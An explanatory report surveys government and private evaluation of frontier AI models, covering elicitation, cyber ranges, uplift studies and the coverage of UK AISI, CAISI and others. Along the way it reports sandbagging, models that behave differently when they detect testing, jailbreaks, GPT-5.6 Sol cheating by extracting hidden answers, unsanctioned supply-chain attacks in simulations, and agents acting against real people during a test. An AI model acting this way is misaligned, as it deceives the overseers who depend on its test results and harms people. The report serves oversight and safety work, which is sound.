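# Frontier AI evaluation at scale: what has been done and what an institution would need to do it

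## What frontier AI evaluation is and what "at scale" would mean

Frontier AI evaluation is the testing of the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, unsafe behaviour and weak safeguards. These are general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the concerns include models helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks and models escaping human control. The companies that build the models do much of the testing. Nonprofits and other private firms do some, as have government institutes since 2023. The best-known government institutes are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, and the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, which has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026.

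A frontier model is one whose performance is at or near the current best. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it trails the best by no more than a year on a broad set of general tests, so a model can lose that status without changing. The paper uses performance rather than the amount of computing used in training because performance bears more directly on risk. The definition determines how many models there are to test. For example, it includes the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put them four to eight months behind the best closed models in December 2025. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless leave open-weight models out of their proposal.

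An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. It is a third-party evaluation if a body other than the developer runs it, and a pre-deployment evaluation if it takes place before the public gets the model. (An audit goes further and also examines the company: its security, its records, how it makes decisions.)

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, which it rarely does on the first request. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a late-2024 post by UK AISI, describes the usual methods: better prompts, fine-tuning (extra training on similar tasks), and scaffolding (software around the model that lets it use tools or try again after an error). After two weeks of this work on one leading model, UK AISI saw the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rise by nearly ten percentage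 points. Evaluators who skip elicitation risk mistaking a weakness in their own set-up for a weakness in the model. They can also overestimate the model's ability if they tune the set-up on the same tasks they later score, so UK AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

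A test's token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write on a task before the test ends. Tokens are the pieces of text that models process, each about the size of a short word. The budget serves as a measure of the computing used, and UK AISI has shown that raising it changes the measured ability.

A model that refuses to discuss a pathogen may still contain detailed information about it, which anyone who gets around the refusal can obtain. Developers therefore sometimes supply a safeguards-off model, a version with refusals or filters reduced or removed. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, worked with both the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a version it called "railfree". Anthropic, the developer of Claude, says its standard practice is to run cybersecurity tests without the cyber safeguards used in its released models.

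### Three kinds of test

Capability tests measure what a model can do. UK AISI grades its cyber tasks by the experience a human would need to complete them. The best models completed fewer than 9% of the apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and about half two years later. No model could complete expert-level tasks before April 2025, but UK AISI has since measured a 73% success rate on them for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Uplift studies are capability tests that compare people working with a model to people with only the internet, to measure how much the model helps. In one such study, UK AISI found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

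Behaviour tests look at what a model tends to do without being asked. One worry is sandbagging, where a model hides an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test. UK AISI ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no case of a model reasoning about an intent to underperform, though in a few cases models noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently. The result is only partly reassuring, because the monitor could miss sandbagging that left no trace in the written reasoning.

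Safeguard tests measure how much effort it takes to get past a model's protections. UK AISI's experts attacked two leading models, released six months apart, looking for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that works across many forbidden requests. They found one for each model. The first took ten minutes with a method that was already public, and the second took more than seven hours and required a new method.

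In December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, made part of this division in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. The taxonomy separates "maximal capability" tests, run before safeguards are added, from safeguard tests, run afterwards, but has no separate category for behaviour. Each kind is worth running separately because a result of one kind is a poor guide to the others. When UK AISI compared models' general ability with their resistance to attack in a public competition, ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance.

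### One evaluation from start to finish

UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 shows the stages of an evaluation. UK AISI began with a risk question, whether a model could take over a company's computer network with no human help. Its staff built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which a full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to takeover, and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. UK AISI's stated practice is to write down and approve the method, the scoring and the form of the report before its staff touch the model, so that a looming release date does not shape them. The model then made ten attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens, and staff scored it by counting completed steps. As The Decoder reported, it achieved a full takeover in three attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. Its scores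 were still climbing when the budget ran out, so the figures are better read as a lower bound. UK AISI then published its report. In the last stage, the developer decides whether to release the model, to whom and with what safeguards, and governments decide how to prepare. Ideally everyone would know beforehand which score should trigger which action, but in late 2024 UK AISI described such thresholds as work it had only begun.

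### Why outsiders test at all

Developers know their models best and have the fullest access to them, but Brundage and colleagues give two main reasons for having outsiders evaluate them too. The first is that developers have a conflict of interest. The company that judges whether a model is safe to release also profits from releasing it, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. The second is groupthink, since members of a close-knit team may stop voicing doubts even when nobody is pressuring them. Brundage and colleagues also cite pre-deployment tests by UK AISI and CAISI, which found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. These results show that outsiders find problems insiders missed, but not what share of all problems outsiders find. An outside body can also run the same tests on rival companies' models, which no developer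 is well placed to do.

Outside testing does not replace the developer's own. UK AISI asks developers for their internal results and for regular technical discussions with their staff, because it needs them to calibrate its tests. It has also said that the science is too young for an evaluation to certify a model as safe.

A government can also contribute classified information. To judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, an evaluator needs to know where real attempts get stuck, who is making them and what they already have, and much of that is secret. A company's biologists can tell whether a model's answer is correct, but they may not be able to tell whether it supplies the one piece a particular group lacks. CAISI's agreements with developers allow for testing in classified environments, and specialists from across the US government may take part, according to NIST's *CAISI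 Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026; NIST is CAISI's parent agency). In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies work closely with UK AISI, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

Governments also lack information that companies have. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued in 2026 that companies keep much of what they know about their models' abilities secret for competitive reasons, and that the federal government was largely unprepared for the jump in cyberattack ability that came with Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Weeks after the Mythos release, the US agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to the model.

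### Four measures of scale

IFP wants CAISI to run evaluations "continuously and at scale" on all models, whether open or proprietary, domestic or foreign. It says a standard set of questions is not enough, because evaluators must experiment to find a model's best performance and read hundreds of pages of its reasoning. It also wants the tests to cover weapons, cyberattacks and hidden backdoors in foreign models. "Scale" here therefore means including all models, testing them in depth, checking for a wide range of risks, and doing so continuously.

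| Measure | Low mark | High mark |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: which developers and models | One or two developers that volunteer | Every frontier model, including open-weight, foreign and unreleased ones |
| Depth: access and effort | A few days of automated questions put to the public version | Safeguards-off models, the model's raw reasoning, large token budgets and weeks of expert work |
| Breadth: which risks | A single risk, such as cyberattack | Chemical, biological and cyber misuse, loss of control, safeguards and effects on society |
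| Continuity: how often | Once, around the release | After every significant change, with regular checks in between |

Coverage matters because developers differ so much. UK AISI found that simple, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent models, while others took specialists many hours to break. An institution that tested only models from companies that volunteer might well be testing those of the more careful developers.

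Even serious evaluators rarely test models in great depth. UK AISI acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do because it often cannot fine-tune them, gives them less compute than they could use, and does not always build scaffolding suited to each model.

An evaluator can't cover more areas by extrapolating from the ones it has tested. UK AISI has seen a model's performance vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one doesn't prove the model would score low in another, let alone in biology.

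On continuity, Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. UK AISI adds that even an unchanged model may need retesting, for instance because outsiders have published a better scaffold. The Decoder reported that when UK AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, it completed the 32-step attack in six attempts out of ten, up from three. With so few attempts, the gap could be due to luck, since two equally able versions would differ by that much about one time in four. But an institution that tested only the first version would have had no way to find out whether the model had improved.

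In practice, an evaluation can do well on some of the four measures and poorly on others. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their scores on standard tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and similar skills. Its coverage is excellent, since it includes open and closed models from many developers, but the tests are shallow and hardly any of them concern danger. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol examined a single model in depth, with access to a railfree version and raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* extended that kind of access to four developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to the most capable models they were using internally. But it was a pilot that covered one risk, misalignment in AI agents working inside those companies, over one month. The leaderboard and METR's work together still don't amount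 to evaluation at scale, because the models on the leaderboard that METR never examined have had no deep test.

The reason for this is how much of skilled people's time testing takes. UK AISI sorts its testing into three tiers. Light, automated tests take a week or two, including the write-up; standard tests, with some manual elicitation and expert attack, take another week or two; and the most intensive, with full expert teams and sometimes uplift studies, take several weeks. Suppose twenty frontier models come out in a year, and each needs a three-week expert study for each of five risks. That makes 300 team-weeks, or a full year's work for about six teams. Light tests of the same twenty models would take one team at most 40 weeks.

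Evaluators can compromise between breadth and depth by testing everything lightly and going deeper only where they find something alarming. UK AISI's tiers work this way. So does at least one developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), under which in-depth tests follow only if preliminary ones cannot rule out a hazardous ability. But light tests use the least elicitation, so they are the most likely to miss an ability the model has. If that happens, the deep test is never run and the mistake goes unnoticed. UK AISI said in 2024 that how far a light test can stand in for a deep one was an open scientific question.

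## What government bodies have tested so far

UK AISI and CAISI have done most of the publicly known government testing of frontier models. The European Union's AI Office, which supervises the companies behind general-purpose models, has so far relied on documents and meetings. An international network of institutes has worked mainly on testing methods. UK AISI publishes far more than the others, so its record is the easiest to judge.

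### UK AISI from 2023 to 2025

UK AISI began testing in November 2023, and by early 2024 it had tested a frontier model before its release. In April 2024 it ran a broader exercise on models already public, covering cyberattack, chemistry and biology, autonomy and safeguards, and found that even basic jailbreaks worked. At the end of 2024, UK AISI and its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before deployment. By December 2025 UK AISI had tested more than 30 systems.

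Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools the results of those two years. For chemistry and biology, UK AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Experts with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions. Models overtook the biologists in early 2024 and the chemists later that year. By 2025 the best biology score was about 1.6 times the experts', or roughly 60%.

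Models were also up to 90% better than human experts at helping with failed laboratory experiments. They did less well at designing a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish. Given only general instructions, they could find the right DNA sequences in online databases but struggled to join them in the right order. An evaluator who had only asked questions would have missed this weakness.

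On autonomy, the best models of late 2023 completed fewer than 5% of the software tasks that take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 the best models completed more than 40%. UK AISI also tested simplified versions of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. Success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. UK AISI found no evidence of a model trying to copy itself spontaneously.

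UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it has tested. Beaumont (2025), then its director, reports in *Our 2025 year in review* that work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse uncovered dozens of them, including new universal jailbreaks. To study AI's effects on society, UK AISI researchers ran experiments with more than 76,000 people on what makes conversational AI persuasive. They also found that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction.

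The pooled results are good evidence about the direction of progress, since UK AISI normally ran each task ten times per model and kept testing for two years. They are less useful for judging whether a particular model is dangerous. UK AISI aimed to describe trends and deliberately avoided comparing models or developers. It also used different methods in different domains. A reader therefore can't tell which of the 30 systems went through a full set of tests and which got only automated questions.

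### UK AISI's tests in 2026

In 2026 UK AISI published several results on named models, most of them about cyberattack. Besides "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network described earlier, it used a second cyber range (simulated network) called "Cooling Tower" to test attacks on industrial control systems. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at first failed to complete Cooling Tower, but UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure shows little about its skill with industrial systems. A newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as the first version of Mythos Preview had.

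Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company's network. They have no defenders watching for intruders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to.

UK AISI also tracks the "time horizon" of models on a set of shorter cyber tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. Length here means the time a human expert would need. UK AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then ran models on all the tasks and calculated the task length at which each model would succeed 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

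In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months, according to its post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The time horizon would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

Nobody can say by how much they beat it, because UK AISI was running out of hard tasks. Only six tasks took experts eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, even though UK AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. When a model passes nearly everything, evaluators learn that its ability is near or above the top of their scale, but not how far above.

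UK AISI responded by building harder ranges. The hardest, "Zero Energy", took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. It follows many of the practices that security experts recommend and, unlike The Last Ones, has no planted route for the model to find. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for three OpenAI models, all tested with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed.

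*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12, with a median of 15.4 hours. Twelve successes in a row put the true success rate above about 74%, with 95% confidence. Henry de Zoete, who runs UK AISI, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the range to last much longer. UK AISI said the results supported OpenAI's judgement that both models had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability, the rating OpenAI had given GPT-6.2 Astra at its launch.

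Some of the year's work examined how models behave. In April, UK AISI published an update on how it tests whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software the victims rely on, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did.

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations to improve security after AI agents in one of its own cyber tests took action against real people. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

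The other interruption came from Washington. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The report came two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. The administration then dropped its request, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited by Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). UK AISI regained access and tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release a month later.

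### CAISI

CAISI has published much less, and its record is largely a count of evaluations. In May 2026 NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased.

The evaluations of American models depend on agreements with their developers. CAISI reached the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements*. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements provide for joint research and for testing models before and after release. Developers often supply models with the safeguards turned off. Experts from other agencies regularly give CAISI feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

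On paper, this is very good access. The five companies include most of the leading American developers of closed models, but not Meta. The US government may also review all the important American releases. A senior official told Politico, in remarks quoted by Stan, that the policy for every new frontier model had been US review before sharing with foreign partners. However, the official was defending the request to keep models from UK AISI, and did not say in those remarks how deep the reviews go or how many of them CAISI does.

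The agreements allow classified testing, so CAISI's work on biological or nuclear risks could be deeper than anything in UK AISI's public reports, but outsiders cannot judge it.

### Government tests of Chinese models

Chinese developers have no such agreements with CAISI, but many of their models are open-weight, so evaluators can test them without permission. These tests usually happen after release, when it is too late to advise the developer to wait.

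CAISI's reports on Chinese models are the most visible part of its work. It evaluated DeepSeek V3.1 and then Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. The Kimi evaluation covered cyberattacks, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. NIST described Kimi K2 Thinking as the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but behind the leading American models and only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

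UK AISI measures how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In July 2026 it reported that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same cyber ability as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI chose these two models because they were candidates for the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks, so the figure describes the best open-weight models, not typical ones.

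Later that month UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. They published their results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model and a few days before it planned to release the weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the two parts of the assessment.

The first was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards turning each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The final and most serious stage is to make the target run any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 never reached this stage, whereas the strongest models reached it for 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average.

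In the second part, The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten.

The assessment gives good reason to think that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading models, because it trailed them by a large margin on both tests. Refusals are unlikely to explain the gaps. Although the evaluators turned safeguards off for the American models, Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. It is much less certain how often Kimi K3 could complete a whole attack. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to above 40%.

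The tests were also narrow, covering cyber ability but not biology, chemistry or loss of control. Moonshot's hosting limited what the evaluators could run, and they estimated the model's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. UK AISI planned to run the same tests on Kimi K3 as on the other open-weight models once its weights were released. Governments can evidently produce a useful result on a foreign model within a week if they accept a few tests on one risk.

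### The AI Office

The EU's AI Office does not appear to have run its own model evaluation. Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of the most advanced models to notify the Commission of these models and to assess and reduce their risks. Over the following year, the AI Office received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them to improve how they do this. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes this work and mentions no tests.

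On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to request access to a model and evaluate it. The European Commission said it would still try the dialogues first and might intensify them, and that it could use the new powers where dialogues were not enough. By early December there was no public sign that it had evaluated a model.

Dialogues have some advantages over testing. They can cover every developer that has to comply, including those that would never volunteer for an outside test, and they can reveal a missing test or a badly argued conclusion. But an official who works only from a developer's results is unlikely to find a dangerous ability that the developer missed.

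### The International Network and the other institutes

Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies like UK AISI, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Many of these institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which UK AISI helped launch and which took its present name in 2025.

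In July 2025 UK AISI reported on the Network's joint testing exercise for AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. The exercise aimed to improve methods for testing agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The Network has since published its members' points of agreement on evaluation and the questions that remain open. It met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue outlining best practice.

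Common methods could eventually help institutes trust each other's tests and cover more by dividing up the models or risks, instead of each starting from scratch. So far there is no sign that the Network divides up frontier testing this way. Its joint work has focused more on how to test than on which models are dangerous.

Institutes in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and China have no widely known record of frontier testing comparable to UK AISI's or CAISI's. This is only weak evidence that they do little, because an institute may report privately to developers or to its own government, and work published in Japanese, Korean or Chinese often gets little notice abroad. The gap is most important for China, because a Chinese institute would be well placed to test models from Moonshot or DeepSeek before release, which UK AISI and CAISI cannot count on doing.

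On the four measures of scale, the public records look like this:

| Body | Coverage | Depth | Breadth | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | More than 30 systems by the end of 2025, later including Chinese ones; depends on developers' consent for closed models before release | High for cyberattack, varied elsewhere | The widest public record: misuse, autonomy, safeguards, behaviour, effects on society | Since 2023, with some retests; two interruptions in 2026 |
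| CAISI | Five American developers by agreement, plus Chinese models | Safeguards-off models and classified settings available; actual effort mostly unknown | National security risks; public results mainly on cyberattack and general ability | Before and after release; frequency unknown |
| AI Office | Potentially every developer of the most advanced models in the EU | No known tests of its own | Developers' handling of systemic risks | Dialogues since August 2025 |
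| International Network | Not its purpose | Shared methods, not full assessments | Agents: data leaks, fraud, cyber threats | Occasional exercises and meetings |

### Why the counts cannot be compared

UK AISI's count of 30 models and CAISI's count of 40 evaluations cannot be compared directly, because one model can undergo several evaluations. CAISI's 40 evaluations could be 40 models tested once each, or ten models tested for four risks each. UK AISI's 30 models could represent 30 evaluations or, if it tested each model in five domains, 150.

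The count also depends on how versions are treated. UK AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview and got noticeably different results. It could reasonably count them as one system or two, and it has not published a rule for counting versions. It is also unclear whether CAISI's 40 include the Chinese models, because NIST gave the figure while describing what the agreements with American developers allow.

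Neither total measures effort, because a light automated test counts the same as a long uplift study. Adding the totals to get 70 government tests would be a mistake, because they cover different periods and probably both include the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

Neither body has published a list of the models it has tested, with the dates, risks, access and effort for each test, so the two cannot be compared properly. UK AISI's pooled report withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. This is sensible, because a good test of whether a model can help make a weapon may itself help someone make one. But a list of models and domains would reveal much less, and it would show the gaps in testing.

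Without such a list, outsiders can't tell how often testing found nothing alarming or how often a result changed a developer's plans. Beaumont says that UK AISI's findings led to concrete fixes, but he doesn't say how many of the vulnerabilities developers closed or whether any developer delayed a release. For CAISI, it is also unclear which models it tested. Its unpublished work could be anything from mostly quick checks to the most thorough testing any government has done.

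Secrecy could also give a misleading picture of how broad the testing is. Results on cyberattacks may be easier to publish than results on biological weapons, where the details could help an attacker. If so, the emphasis on cyber in UK AISI's 2026 publications is weaker evidence of its priorities than it seems.

### Does UK AISI already work at scale?

UK AISI tested more than 30 systems in just over two years, which is more than one a month. It has tested closed models before their release and Chinese models soon after theirs. Its tests have covered weapons-related knowledge, cyberattack, autonomy, safeguards, misaligned behaviour and persuasion, and it has repeated many of them for long enough to measure trends. In the UK government's announcement of the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, UK AISI's chief technology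 officer, Jade Leung, called the report the most robust public evidence from a government body so far. She is hardly a neutral judge, but no other government body has published anything that clearly contradicts her.

UK AISI's supporters can also point to the depth of its testing. It gave models a large token budget for each attempt on its cyber ranges and spent five months building Zero Energy. It also has pre-deployment access to leading models and priority access to public supercomputers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call it highly effective, citing the dozens of vulnerabilities it has found before models were released and the non-profits around the world that use its testing tools. If light tests can reliably pick out the models that need deep ones, testing 30 systems in two years might be enough.

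The strongest objection is that UK AISI does well on each measure, but with different models. The public record for 2026 covers cyber risk for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and the two Astra models, but it covers other risks for far fewer models. UK AISI's list of publications up to late October 2026 includes no report on how much any of these models would help someone make a biological weapon, although two studies that month dealt with specialised biological AI tools.

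Even the cyber column is incomplete. UK AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other developers' models. Until it does, nobody outside those companies can say whether the latest Claude or Gemini models could break into the same network. The lack of results for Mythos 5.1 is more serious. Anthropic's strongest cyber models are the ones a government would most want to test, and Anthropic gave this one to a group of American organisations without first giving UK AISI access. The same could happen with any model in the grid when an institute has no legal power to demand access.

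Tests also become outdated quickly. UK AISI spent five months on a test that the newest models passed on their first attempt. It will soon need a harder one, and building each new range takes its most skilled people away from testing models. More money to hire builders might help, but each test would still be expensive for the short time it is useful.

The evidence that UK AISI does not yet test frontier models at scale is stronger than the evidence that it does. It comes close on cyberattack, where it has tested many of the leading models, open and closed, with large token budgets and repeated attempts. On other risks, its public record shows wide interest and some deep studies, but not regular deep testing of each new frontier model. Unpublished tests could make its work broader than the public record shows, and this judgement might have to change if UK AISI released a list of them. However,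 UK AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 to test before its release, so unpublished tests could not fill that gap in coverage.

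## What private evaluators and the developers themselves have tested

Private evaluators fill some gaps in the government record, especially on biology and on scheming, where a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. But most of their published work concerns models from two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Public leaderboards cover many more models, but in less depth. The developers themselves run the most tests, but they have a commercial interest in the models they test.

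### METR

METR tests whether AI agents can carry out long technical tasks on their own, including AI research. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine reports on particular models in 2025 and two in 2026, up to late November. OpenAI or Anthropic cooperated in eight of the eleven. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, which METR tested after release without the companies' involvement.

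The drop from nine reports to two doesn't mean METR did less in 2026. Besides its pilot study of four developers, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of its models automating research, and in November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

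METR covers the most models with its time horizon measurements, which work much like UK AISI's but include general software and machine learning tasks as well as cyber ones. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process. Staff first work out how to get the best from a model on a small set of tasks. They then run it six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all, and check the runs for cheating. This takes at least one to two weeks. Between March 2025 and May 2026, METR added about 20 models from seven developers, including Google, xAI and Moonshot AI. It warns that its capacity is limited and that it may skip some releases. In mid-2026 it had not measured some models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

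Even 1,000 runs may not establish how capable a model is. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that spelled out the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, as it usually does, it estimated that the model would succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert about 11 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours. When it excluded the runs with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, partly because of benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, so this outside evaluation relied partly on the developer's own tests.

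A METR report can also be narrow. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. It asked whether AI was dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic, or would do so with the new model, and did not try to judge how the model tends to behave. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

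### Scheming, biology and cyberattack

Apollo Research looks for scheming and for related behaviour such as deception, sabotage and sandbagging. The list in Apollo Research's *Scheming research* has seven assessments in 2025 and six in 2026, up to July. Nine of the 13 concerned OpenAI models, three concerned Anthropic models and one concerned a Meta model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a fourteenth, from September. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks.)

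These assessments vary widely in size. Apollo ran six tests on GPT-4.5 and 26 on GPT-5, and declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6, although that model is on the list. It found evidence of sandbagging in a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas UK AISI had found none in more than 2,700 transcripts. Both findings can be right, because Apollo designs scenarios to bring out such behaviour, while UK AISI was searching records of past tests. In May 2026 Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark recognised evaluations more often than any model it had previously studied. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence for such a model, since it may behave differently when it thinks nobody is testing it.

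SecureBio tests AI models for biological risks, an area in which UK AISI has published little about 2026 models. In 2026, SecureBio assessed at least three OpenAI models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a version representative of OpenAI's planned release beat every earlier model on three of four knowledge tests. A version without guardrails found a way past some of the screening systems meant to catch dangerous DNA orders, though SecureBio thought a malicious actor would find the method inconvenient in practice.

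SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra led to a fix. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and adds separate filters around them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with the filters off, rarely refused to help with evading screening and refused less often than earlier models. SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with all their safeguards on had refused throughout, so the filters would probably have stopped ordinary users even without the fix, but they would have been the only protection. SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the model's release.

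The security company Irregular tests models' cyber abilities. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 100% success rate for the model in simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85% for Sol, and 52% on evasion, compared with 51%. Both models scored too close to the maximum on the network test for it to show the difference between them, but UK AISI's much harder Zero Energy range clearly separated the two. Irregular also found that Astra could not break into fully hardened targets.

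Transluce emphasises white-box evaluation, which means studying a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Unlike METR and Apollo, it has no widely known series of reports on successive model releases. Brundage and colleagues found that outsiders very rarely get white-box access to closed models, so Transluce's speciality is hardest to apply to those models, which matter most here.

Together, outside evaluators tested GPT-5.6 Sol in depth on most of the main risks, which the government record alone did not offer for any single model. METR tested it for autonomy, Apollo for scheming, SecureBio for biology and Irregular for cyberattack. OpenAI also published UK AISI's results on the model's alignment and on how easily people can monitor it. This range of testing happened because OpenAI gave several evaluators access at about the same time. No comparable set of public reports exists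 for any Gemini model.

### Public leaderboards

Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard run models from many developers through the same benchmarks. Artificial Analysis mainly helps customers choose a model, Epoch AI is a research group that tracks progress over time, and the Princeton team compares models working as agents. All three can test any model with a public interface without an agreement with its developer, so they can cover new models quickly and include Chinese ones.

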